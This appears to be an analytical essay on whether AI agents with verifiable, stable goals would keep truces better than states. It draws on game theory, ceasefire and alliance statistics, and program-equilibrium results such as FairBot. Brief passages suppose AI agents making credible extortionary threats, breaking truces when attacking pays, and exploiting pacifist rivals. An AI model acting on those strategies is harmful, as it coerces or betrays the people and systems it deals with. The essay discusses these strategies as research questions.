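# Would AI agents with verifiable, stable goals keep truces better than human states?

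## The claim, and how the risk of a broken truce is measured

A truce is an agreement between rivals not to attack one another, made where no higher power, such as a court or police force, can enforce it. It therefore lasts only as long as every party keeps it. States at war make truces, and so do governments and rebel movements. A deliberate breach by one party is called a defection.

Researchers studying artificial intelligence have begun to examine truces because AI agents, software systems that pursue goals through long chains of action, may come to bargain with one another or with humans over stakes large enough to fight for. Some writers think AI agents could keep truces better than states do, because a rival could read an agent's code and no election, coup or death would change its goals. Others expect truces involving AI to be more fragile than truces between humans.

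### Why a truce can fail when both sides want it

Game theorists usually model the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry traces the game to an experiment of early 1950, in which the researchers Flood and Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. Albert Tucker supplied the story of prisoners and sentences, to make the idea accessible to psychologists. In the case of a truce, each party either holds its fire or attacks. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

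| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds fire, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding. Attacking is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice.

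*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of how AI research might help agents cooperate, stresses that both players already know everything about the game, so more understanding or talk would not help them. They lack the ability to bind themselves. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one or both would later have reason to break it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

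Real wars involve more than two choices, but the same problem arises. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein models two parties disputing a pot of resources, part of which would be destroyed by fighting. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot by fighting, so any division that gives each of them more than 0.4 is better for both than war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fight. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer.

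A popular third answer is that some stakes cannot be divided. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems too, because the parties could draw lots for the prize instead of fighting if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

### The claim in four premises

Verifiable and stable goals look like a remedy for both of Fearon's mechanisms, since a rival could check an agent's intentions today and count on them tomorrow. Spelled out, the argument runs:

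1. States break truces largely because leaders change and intentions are hidden.
2. Other parties can check an AI agent's goals.
3. Those goals stay fixed.
4. An agent with checked and fixed goals will go on complying.

The first premise is a matter for the historical record. The others are about machines, most of which do not exist yet.

Leskelä comes close to stating the whole claim in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. She starts from the view, common in international relations, that nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely because they have no reliable way to commit to peace. She suggests that AI systems could escape that pattern if they had a much greater ability to commit, but she finds potentially serious drawbacks in every mechanism she examines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out promises with conditions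 too complex for an ordinary contract. An AI system could also commit to erasing a secret, which no human can reliably do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes something like a truce in an arms race, in which future agents that run AI companies could commit not to build systems beyond certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, as long as others do the same.

Goldstein, the clearest doubter, argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can properly interpret the systems, and their power may grow in sudden jumps. Some of his reasons, such as the lack of any shared military history, apply mainly to conflict between humans and AI. But the difficulty of interpreting the systems and their rapid growth in power would also make a truce between two AI agents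 harder to keep.

Leskelä is herself unsure whether anyone could check an AI agent's goals. People in early discussions of AI safety imagined elegant designs with compact, readable goals, but systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque as brains and much more varied. Independently trained machines also lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to reading one another, and she concedes that humans could turn out to be the more credible party.

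The last premise looks the weakest, even if all the earlier ones hold. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A verifiable, stable goal may therefore be a goal of conquest. A rival who verifies it learns something valuable, but can't conclude from this alone that the truce is safe.

Another worry is that agents able to make more credible commitments can also make more credible threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of extortion by agents that can bind themselves to carry out a threat. Leskelä is less worried, because checking a commitment usually takes some effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has good reason not to help. She makes an exception for crude automatic mechanisms, which need little checking and are well suited to destructive threats.

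### Checking a goal and checking conduct

In the claim, "verifiable" tends to shift between two meanings. A goal is verifiable if another party can check it without relying on the agent's word. For conduct to be verifiable, the other party must be able to check the agent's decision procedure, and so know both the agent's goal and what it will do.

A chess program has a verifiable goal, since everyone knows that it plays to win and the rules define winning, but its human opponent still cannot predict its next move. A program that plays tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, is predictable even to someone who doesn't know what its owner wants, because it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did last.

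Stability is separate from both. A stable goal stays the same as the agent learns, modifies itself or gives way to a successor. An AI system might keep one goal for centuries, but this wouldn't reassure its rivals if nobody could interpret its network. Or an inspector might read every line of a program, and its owner might rewrite it the next day. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments made through code have known weaknesses, including that the other side may be unable to inspect the code fully and that someone may modify it after the inspection.

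How much it helps to verify goals alone depends on why the truce is in danger. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a game in which two researchers choose what to work on. One strictly prefers a certain problem, and the other is happy with either problem as long as they collaborate. If the second researcher doesn't know the first one's preference, they may choose different problems, which is worse for both. Knowing the preference is enough to bring them together. Similarly, verifiable goals would greatly help a truce that is in danger only because one side wrongly fears the other's intentions.

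In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player has reason to expect an attack because it knows exactly what the other wants. Verifying goals removes misplaced fear of an attack, but the temptation to attack remains.

Verifiable conduct can remove the temptation to break a truce. Suppose B can see that A runs a procedure that holds fire if and only if B does. B's only options are then mutual restraint, worth 3, and mutual attack, worth 1, so B keeps the truce. Theorists have built programs that cooperate this way by reading each other's code, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the early ones were brittle and needed the two programs' code to match exactly.

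An AI agent could also make its promises credible by changing its goals, though this fits poorly with the demand that they stay fixed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers a game between a person called Alice and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities). The AGI promises Alice a reward for playing "Nice", but the promise is not credible, and the AGI does worse as a result. It would do better, even by its original utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes), if it could visibly rewrite that function to penalize breaking its word heavily.

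The same method works on the payoffs above. Suppose both parties rewrite their goals so that attacking a rival who holds fire earns 3 fewer points. Against such a rival, attacking now earns 2 and holding fire earns 3, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because a party that holds fire alone still gets 0, and each side would need some assurance about which equilibrium to expect. Credibility here comes from changing a goal in public, and the new goal's stability matters only after that change.

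### Hazard and survival

To compare truces one needs a measure of how fragile they are over time. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a truce breaks at time t, given that it has held so far. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that it is still in force at time t. Over a short interval dt, a surviving truce breaks with probability h(t)dt, so S falls by h(t)S(t)dt. Solving that equation gives

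$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

The integral is the total hazard accumulated since the truce began. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, it reaches 1 after a century, so the probability that the truce lasts that long is S(100) = exp(−1), or about 37%. In his risk analysis of nuclear deterrence, for example, Hellman estimated the risk of deterrence failing to be on the order of 1% per year. He used a deliberately simple method and called for much more thorough work, so his figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

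Most people would expect a truce that has held for decades to be safer than a new one. But a falling hazard is not enough to make a truce permanent. If h(t) = a/(1+t), the accumulated hazard is a·ln(1+t), which grows without limit, and S(t) = (1+t)^(−a) sinks to zero. If h(t) = a/(1+t)², the accumulated hazard never exceeds a, and the truce has a chance of exp(−a) of lasting for ever. With a = 0.1 and time in years, both curves start at a rate of 10% a year, ten times worse than the constant case:

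| Hazard per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, constant | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1/(1+t) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1/(1+t)² | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

A truce can last for ever only if its hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) reached a similar result for yearly steps in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. If the annual probability of nuclear war falls by a constant factor each year, the eventual probability stays below 1, whatever the starting point. If the annual probability doesn't fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain. For instance, a risk that starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year adds up to 0.2, which leaves about an 82% chance that war never comes.

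A truce that is certain to break eventually can still last a long time. With a constant hazard of one in a million per year, the probability of survival also approaches zero, but it takes roughly 700,000 years to fall to a half. For most purposes, the size of the hazard over the next century matters more than the eventual limit of the survival probability, although that limit matters for agents that expect to exist indefinitely.

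### Splitting the hazard by cause

The total hazard is a sum over causes:

$$h(t) = h_{\text{ruler}}(t) + h_{\text{error}}(t) + h_{\text{drift}}(t) + h_{\text{betrayal}}(t)$$

- **Change of ruler or system.** A new government comes to power, or a new AI system takes over from an old one, and does not keep its predecessor's promise.
- **Misjudgement and false alarm.** A party attacks because it wrongly believes that the other has attacked or is about to.
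- **Drift of goals.** What a party pursues changes without anyone having planned it, although the same ruler or system stays in place.
- **Deliberate betrayal for gain.** A party with unchanged goals and a correct view of the facts finds that breaking the truce pays.

Risk analysts have broken down the risk of nuclear war in a similar way. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) combine the probabilities of separate scenarios into a total. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the paper, counts 14 scenarios, which differ in, for example, whether a state intends a first strike, whether escalation is deliberate and whether there is a false alarm.

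The sum is correct only if each breach is counted once. Suppose a new president breaks a truce and attacks. If the old president would have done the same given the same opportunity, the breach counts as a betrayal for gain. Otherwise, it counts as a result of the change of ruler. Historians cannot always tell which it was.

Because the hazards add up, the total cannot fall below the one that is hardest to reduce. Halving a constant hazard of 1% a year raises a truce's chance of surviving a century from 37% to 61%, but its chance of lasting forever is still zero. Stable goals would reduce the risk from drift and, if successors inherit them, from changes of system. Verifiable goals would reduce misjudgements of intentions, but not errors caused by a faulty sensor or by Fearon's other kind of private information, each side's strength. Preventing betrayal for gain would depend mostly on verifiable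 conduct.

The causes are also not independent, so a device that reduces the risk from one can increase the risk from another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, the automated Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. It secured the commitment to retaliate but left little chance of overriding a mistaken trigger. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to overrule the system, but they trusted it.

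## How often human states break truces, and why

Wars between states often stop more than once. A research review in the newsletter Abroad Review, *how do wars end*, counts 52 interstate wars from 1946 to 2023, in which fighting ended 72 times. Diplomacy ended it 33 times, and the other 39 times one side won or the fighting petered out. If every extra ending belongs to a war that stopped and then resumed, at least 20 of the 72 endings, or 28%, did not last. The real share could be lower, because a war with several participants may end for some of them before the others, or higher, because renewed fighting may be counted as a new war.

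Even an exact share of truces broken would be a poor standard for AI agents, because it would count a ceasefire that broke after a week the same as one that broke after thirty years. Political scientists who study ceasefires therefore estimate the hazard rate, the risk that a ceasefire still in force will break at a given time, and ask what raises or lowers it.

### Ceasefires between states

Virginia Page Fortna took this approach in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), which asks why peace lasts after some wars and not after others. Her method, hazard analysis, uses both how long each peace lasted and whether it failed. A ceasefire that still holds when the data end counts as evidence that peace lasted at least that long. The analysis then estimates how much each feature of a ceasefire raises or lowers the risk that peace will fail at a given time, with other features held equal.

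Fortna argues that ceasefires last through reciprocity, meaning that each side holds its fire because the other would otherwise resume the war. In her account, this works under three conditions. Each side has to stand to lose more than it would gain by going back to war. Each side has to be reasonably sure of the other's intentions. And accidents, such as a patrol that strays over the line and gets shot at, must not grow into a war that neither government wanted.

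Ceasefire agreements can contain measures that help with each condition. A demilitarized zone keeps the armies apart, which makes surprise attacks harder and accidental clashes less likely. Under an explicit guarantee, an outside power promises to act if the peace breaks down, which gives an attacker more to lose. Peacekeepers can report who fired first, and a joint commission lets the two sides raise complaints before they retaliate. Fortna found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, and she names these four measures in particular as affecting its duration.

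Fortna found that strong agreements still had an effect after controlling for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, how strong the two sides were and other factors. This is evidence against the objection that states sign strong agreements when they already want peace, and that the agreements themselves do nothing. Fortna (2018) also found, in *Peace Time*, that states usually put more effort into the agreement where peace is harder to achieve. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate how much the strong ones help. No statistical control can fully capture how badly a government wants peace, but the obvious bias seems to make strong agreements look less effective than they are.

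*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviews numerous studies of how third-party peacekeeping affects violence. It finds a strong link between peacekeepers and peace, despite the missions' well-known problems.

Outside help matters especially in civil wars, because the settlement tends to destroy the means of enforcing it. Two states can both keep their armies and answer a breach with force, but a rebel movement that disarms and joins a shared government has little left to answer with. The position of AI agents would depend on the terms of their truce. Agents that kept separate means of retaliation would resemble the two states, while an agent that had to hand over its servers or submit to its rival's control would resemble the rebels.

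None of Fortna's four measures lets anyone inspect what a government ultimately wants. But an observer in a demilitarized zone can see whether there are tanks in it, and infer something about intentions from that. Human states can therefore already verify some of each other's conduct, so the fair comparison for AI agents is a truce with observers and a buffer zone, not an unmonitored truce, which would be much easier to beat.

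Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) found that changes in the two sides' relative capabilities were the main cause of renewed war. A state that has grown stronger may want better terms because it can expect more from a second war than the ceasefire gave it, and monitoring does not remove that motive. A war might also recur because the peace left the original dispute unresolved or because nothing enforced the settlement.

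This finding counts against the claim that AI agents would keep truces better. A state that attacks because it has become stronger may have the same ruler and aims as it had at the ceasefire, and its rival may have understood those aims well. Stable, verified goals would not prevent this kind of deliberate betrayal for gain.

Werner and Fortna also both found that peace is most fragile just after the fighting ends and that the risk of renewed war falls as peace lasts, although some of this fall may occur merely because weak ceasefires break first and leave the strong ones. The first years of a truce between AI agents should therefore be compared with the first years after a human war. Comparing a new AI truce with the long peace between France and Germany, for example, would set too hard a test for the AI agents. An AI truce that held for five years, however, would have beaten only the human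 record for young truces.

### Promises to allies

Researchers have a longer series of data on alliances than on ceasefires. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000), a standard work in the field, defines an alliance as a written agreement in which states promise to aid one another in a conflict, to stay neutral, to refrain from fighting each other, or to consult in a crisis. Researchers then look for wars in which such a promise applied and count how often the state kept it.

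Estimates of how often states honour their alliances have varied widely. In the 1980s, studies by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King found that states did so in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that these studies counted states as breaking promises they had never made. A state that has promised only to consult its partner, for example, does not break its word by staying out of the partner's war. They counted only cases in which the treaty's own conditions for action had arisen, and found that states kept 74.5% of their promises between 1816 and 1945.

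The conditions can be narrow. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives the example of SEATO, an alliance whose treaty limited the American duty of defence to cases of communist aggression. When India attacked Pakistan, another member, in 1971, the treaty did not oblige the United States to help. (A separate agreement of 1959 between the two countries did.)

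Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied much the same method to a longer period, 1816 to 2003, and got a much lower figure. States kept 50% of their promises overall and 41.18% of those in defence pacts. Most of the fall comes from the period after the Second World War. Storm gives the number of times war tested an alliance in each period of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, along with a figure of 13.95% for defence promises kept, which exactly matches 6 of the 43 later cases. Since 41.18% of all 102 cases is 42, the remaining 36 kept promises must fall in the earlier period:

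| Defence alliances | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the period | 104 | 178 |
| Share that war put to the test | 53% | 19% |
| Number of tests | 59 | 43 |
| Promises kept (calculated) | 36 (61%) | 6 (14%) |

Even the earlier 61% is below the 74.5% that Leeds, Long and Mitchell found. Their count included offensive and non-aggression pacts as well as defence pacts, and the two teams may have used different thresholds for what counted as joining a war. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann required an ally to contribute at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths.

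Storm doubts that the table shows a collapse of good faith after 1945, mainly because of how the cases enter the data. An alliance that deters attackers is never tested, so it never appears as a success. Attackers also have reason to choose states whose allies look unreliable, so the alliances that are tested are likely to be less reliable than most. NATO is missing from the tests. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data leave this out because they cover only wars between states and the attacker was not a state.

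The wording of treaties has changed too. The United States concluded more than a third of its post-war defence alliances under President Eisenhower, who took care to avoid tight commitments. Almost all American two-party defence treaties oblige each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying the scale, form or deadline of that action. A researcher who reads this wording as a duty to go to war will find many breaches that a lawyer might not.

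Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, the United States kept none of its alliance promises after 1945. Storm traces this verdict to five tests. One was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in which the United States took military measures but did not join a war on Taiwan's side. Two more came from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. Few people would call it treachery to stay out of that war, because the United States had promised to defend both countries and could not fight for one without fighting against the other.

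So the 14% probably understates how far allies can trust one another today. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe whether an untested ally would have helped. The older figure of about 75% is less affected by this problem, since war tested most defence alliances before 1945, but it describes a world without nuclear weapons, in which great powers regularly fought each other.

Alliances are only a proxy for truces. Truces should be easier to keep in one respect, because a state keeps one by not attacking, whereas an alliance may require it to enter a war. But allies usually share an enemy, while the parties to a truce are enemies and may see a chance to attack each other at any time. Non-aggression pacts are the closest to truces, because a state breaks one by fighting its partner, but the headline figures combine them with very different kinds of promises.

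The units also differ. The 75% figure is the chance that a state keeps its promise when a war calls for it, and doesn't measure how often such wars occur. If a war tested an alliance once every fifty years on average, and the ally stayed away half the time, the chance of a breach would be 0.5/50, or 1% a year. With a test every five years and a 75% record, it would be 0.25/5, or 5% a year. The second ally keeps its promise more often when tested, but its agreement is five times as likely to be broken in a given year. An AI agent that passed 99% of its tests could still be a dangerous partner if it faced a new test every day, because it would fail about once every 100 days on average.

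### What a change of leader does

Some of the alliance data bear directly on the premise that human agreements fail because leaders change. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied when states ended alliances before their scheduled date, using alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They counted a new leader as a change only if the leader's supporting coalition, meaning the groups in society that back the leader, was also different, as when a government of landowners gave way to one backed by urban workers.

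In non-democracies, a change of supporting coalition went together with early termination. In democracies it had no effect on the probability of termination.

This supports the premise only in part. A change of coalition did not affect democracies' alliances, even though democracies replace their leaders often and on schedule, so elections are a poor example of why human agreements break. The evidence points to coups, revolutions and contested successions, in which a new group takes power and few institutions bind it to what the last group signed.

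The contribution of leadership change to the hazard is the product of two numbers, the yearly rate at which new coalitions take power and the chance that such a change ends the agreement:

$$h_{\text{ruler}} = r \times q$$

As an invented example, if a new coalition takes over a dictatorship every twenty years (r = 0.05) and each one has a 10% chance of ending the agreement (q = 0.1), turnover adds 0.5% a year to the hazard. A democracy that changes its coalition every eight years has a higher r, but if its q is close to zero, turnover adds almost nothing. An AI agent could lower the hazard either by rarely being replaced by a different system or by having successors that keep the agreement.

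The comparison calls for caution. A state that ends an alliance early may do so openly and peacefully, which is far less serious than attacking a former enemy. Democratic leaders also tend to write narrower promises, which commit them only in circumstances where they expect to be willing to fight, so their alliances may appear stable partly because they promised less. And finding no effect in the data does not prove that q is zero.

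In a summary of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, Nieman and Gibler argue instead that allies' reliability depends on their strategic situation and their opportunities to renege, rather than on their domestic institutions. They observe that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are also the most sceptical that the alliance will defend them, although most of its members are democracies. Both findings can be true, since ending a treaty early and failing to fight for an ally in a war are different acts. But if Nieman and Gibler are right about war, an agent whose goals never changed would still be unreliable whenever its situation gave it a good opportunity to renege.

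The Korean armistice of 1953 fits this emphasis on circumstances. It has outlasted every leader who was in power when it began, and it has survived coups in the South and two hereditary successions in the North. One case proves little, but a truce can evidently survive many changes of leadership when neither side expects to gain from a new war.

### When a new leader helps

A change of leader can also repair an agreement. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), McGillivray and Smith use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which leaders choose how much to cooperate and each side sees the other's choice only imperfectly. In their model, foreign states punish a leader who cheated by refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office, then start cooperating again with the next one.

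The citizens must then decide whether to remove the leader who broke the truce. With the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 3 a round from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual attack. Suppose the leader would otherwise stay in power for five more rounds. The country would lose 2 a round by keeping the leader, or 10 in all. If removing the leader would do less than 10 in harm, the citizens do better to remove them, and the neighbours return to cooperation. If removal would take a bloody uprising that does 50 in harm, the citizens keep the leader and the hostility continues.

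The leader can foresee all this. A leader who is easy to remove would lose office by cheating, so the promise is credible. Foreign states have less reason to believe a leader who is hard to remove and could cheat and survive. McGillivray and Smith conclude that leaders who are easy to replace can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. In their model, the possibility of turnover helps make the promise credible, which is nearly the opposite of the premise that turnover undermines it.

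Ending the punishment also matters. If the neighbours punished the country permanently, a single breach would deprive both sides of the benefits of peace for ever, even under leaders who had nothing to do with it. There is some evidence that states keep track of individual leaders. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler (2008) found in data on alliance formation that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new ones.

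*The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) offers a broader test, using trade between pairs of countries. It compares political systems by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, which is large in a democracy and small in an autocracy. Trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed, but in autocracies a change of leader led to a decline in trade. However, when relations had already soured, measured by a large drop in trade below its historical level, a new leader in an autocracy restored them.

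Trade is very different from war, and a merchant who loses a market can look for another. Still, the pattern suggests that permanent goals would both help and hurt an agent. While the truce holds, its rival need not fear that a successor with different goals will take over. After a deliberate breach, though, the rival faces the same agent with the same goals, and has reason to expect it to do the same again in the same circumstances. When a human leader breaks a truce, the other side can wait for an election, a coup or the leader's death. With an AI agent, it would have to deter the agent, change what the agent gains by attacking, or get somebody to replace the model.

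## How agents that can read each other's code could hold to an agreement

A state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but the threat is weak if the first strike would destroy the means of retaliation. If two agents can read each other's code, each can also base its decision on what the other's program will do, and so respond to a planned attack before it happens.

Game theorists study this with program games. Each party submits a program that reads the other's code and then decides, once, whether to hold fire or attack. Moshe Tennenholtz defined the central concept, program equilibrium, in 2004, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). In a program equilibrium, the programs can read one another and no party would gain by submitting a different one.

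### A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

The oldest example is a program that compares its rival's code with its own, character by character. It holds fire if the two are identical and attacks otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back through Rubinstein (1998) and Howard (1988) to McAfee (1984). Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

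Suppose A submits CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. The result depends on what B submits:

| B's program | A's program | B's program then | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of CliqueBot | holds fire | holds fire | 3, 3 |
| Always attacks | attacks | attacks | 1, 1 |
| Always holds fire | attacks | holds fire | 5, 0 |
| CliqueBot with one changed comment | attacks | attacks | 1, 1 |

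B does best by submitting an exact copy of A's program. B can never get 5, because A's program holds fire only against a program that will hold fire too. The same reasoning applies to A, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, even though the parties play only once and can't punish each other later.

The last row shows how brittle this is. The computer ignores comments, which are notes for human readers, so the two programs work the same way. But each finds a mismatch, and both attack. Critch points out that the same would happen if one side wrote its program in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to draw it up in advance.

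Rivals could negotiate a single program and both install it, much as states sign a single treaty text. Even then, if one side fixed a bug in its copy, the truce would end unless the other side made the same change at the same moment.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a cooperative rival whatever its code looked like. Their simplest candidate, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the rival will hold fire against it. If it finds one, it holds fire; otherwise it attacks. Such proofs are possible because logicians can encode programs as numbers and use the ordinary axioms of arithmetic to prove facts about what the programs do. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never holds fire against a program that attacks it.

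FairBot attacks a program that always attacks, because it finds no proof that the program will hold fire. It holds fire against a program that always holds fire, because the proof is easy. Two FairBots also hold fire against each other, but this is harder to see. Each holds fire only after proving that the other will, so it looks as though neither can complete its proof first and both will attack. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, without giving them a hint, and all of them got it wrong at first.

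In fact both hold fire. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let p be the statement "both FairBots hold fire". The argument has three steps:

1. If there were a proof of p, each FairBot would find it, learn that the other was going to hold fire, and hold fire itself. So if p is provable, p is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on reading the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
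3. Löb's theorem states that if the axioms can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", they can also prove p itself. So a proof of p exists, and both FairBots find it.

The third step has a short proof, though it seems to derive p from nothing. Logicians construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then p is true". Suppose L had a proof. Then the axioms would also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L would prove p. By step 1, p would then be true. This establishes that if L is provable, p is true, which is what L says. The reasoning is therefore a proof of L, and p follows. The self-referring sentence handles the whole loop at once, so nobody has to work through an endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves".

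FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also cooperate when they use different axioms, as long as those axioms have enough in common.

The original FairBot cannot run on a real computer because its search for a proof has no limit. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and attacks if none of them shows that the rival will hold fire. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs hold fire whenever k is large enough, even though one might expect proofs about each other's proofs to outgrow any fixed length. If k is too small, both attack. Two differently written programs can also cooperate if each searches longer proofs when the rival's code is longer.

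The outcome depends on which action the program treats as its default. The reverse of FairBot holds fire unless it can prove that its rival will attack. Two of these programs will attack each other, even though their rule looks more peaceful than FairBot's, because the same argument with the two actions swapped shows that they will prove that both attack. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects similar surprises, where designs that seem bound to fight cooperate, or the other way round.

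*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a question earlier work left open, at least for its own proof system: what happens when FairBot meets the peaceful-looking program. Swapping "hold fire" and "attack" everywhere in the code turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must do opposite things. FairBot never holds fire against an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks, and the peaceful-looking program gets 0. Anyone drafting a truce in code would need to check such results mathematically, because common sense about which rule is more generous gives the wrong answer here.

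Another result from Barasz and colleagues is less encouraging for peace. They regard it as a flaw that FairBot holds fire against a program that always holds fire, since FairBot would score higher by attacking. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also checks that its rival would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but attacks an unconditional pacifist, which gets it 5 instead of 3 in the payoffs used here. An agent that wants a truce with PrudentBot has to show that it will hold fire against PrudentBot but would not hold fire against an aggressor.

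These programs remain far from practical. Even with a limit on proof length, the search would take impossibly long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results mathematically and had software check the proofs, instead of running the programs. They also found pairings whose outcome nobody knows. In one, a FairBot with a limit on proof length faces a program that holds fire unless its rival's code is one particular text. To confirm that this program will hold fire, the FairBot has to prove that the program's own search will fail, and whether that proof fits within the limit depends on an open problem in logic. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when asked whether intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They mention the intractable computations and, above all, the assumption that the parties can exchange their source code with perfect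 reliability.

### Cooperating by simulation

A more direct method is to run the rival's program and see what it does. If both sides try this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on without end. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 a program that, with a small probability, holds fire without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the rival and copies what it does.

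With a probability of 5%, a chain of such simulations runs to 20 programs on average. The last program holds fire, the one simulating it does the same, and the decision passes up the chain until both real programs hold fire. Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, because a rival that always attacks will find it holding fire 5% of the time. But that rival gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it has no incentive to attack.

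Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBots, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so rivals need not agree on a method. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the chain of simulations behaves like a repeated game, with each simulation as another round. Programs can therefore reciprocate within a single decision, while states can do so only over years. But the paper also finds a "huge gap" between the agreements that earlier simulation methods could sustain and those that exact-copy programs could.

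### What the theorems leave open

Program equilibrium adds peaceful outcomes to the game, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always attacks, A can do no better than attack, and the same is true for B if A's program always attacks. Two parties that expect each other to attack can therefore stay at war even when each can read the other's code.

The theory also permits very unfair truces. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which shows that programs can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* notes that Kalai and colleagues extended this to a more general model of commitments. In the game used here, each side can guarantee itself 1. Suppose A's program attacks 60% of the time and holds fire 40% of the time, as long as B's program always holds fire.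 If B's program does anything else, A's always attacks. A then gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 and B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is a bad deal for B, but 1.2 is better than 1, so B has no reason to submit another program.

B could write a program that demands the 4.2 for itself. If both sides did so, neither demand would be met and they would fight. Readable code turns the prisoner's dilemma into a bargaining problem, and Barasz and colleagues list the resolution of such conflicts as an open question. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect agents to compete to commit first, since the first to commit can take nearly all of the gains.

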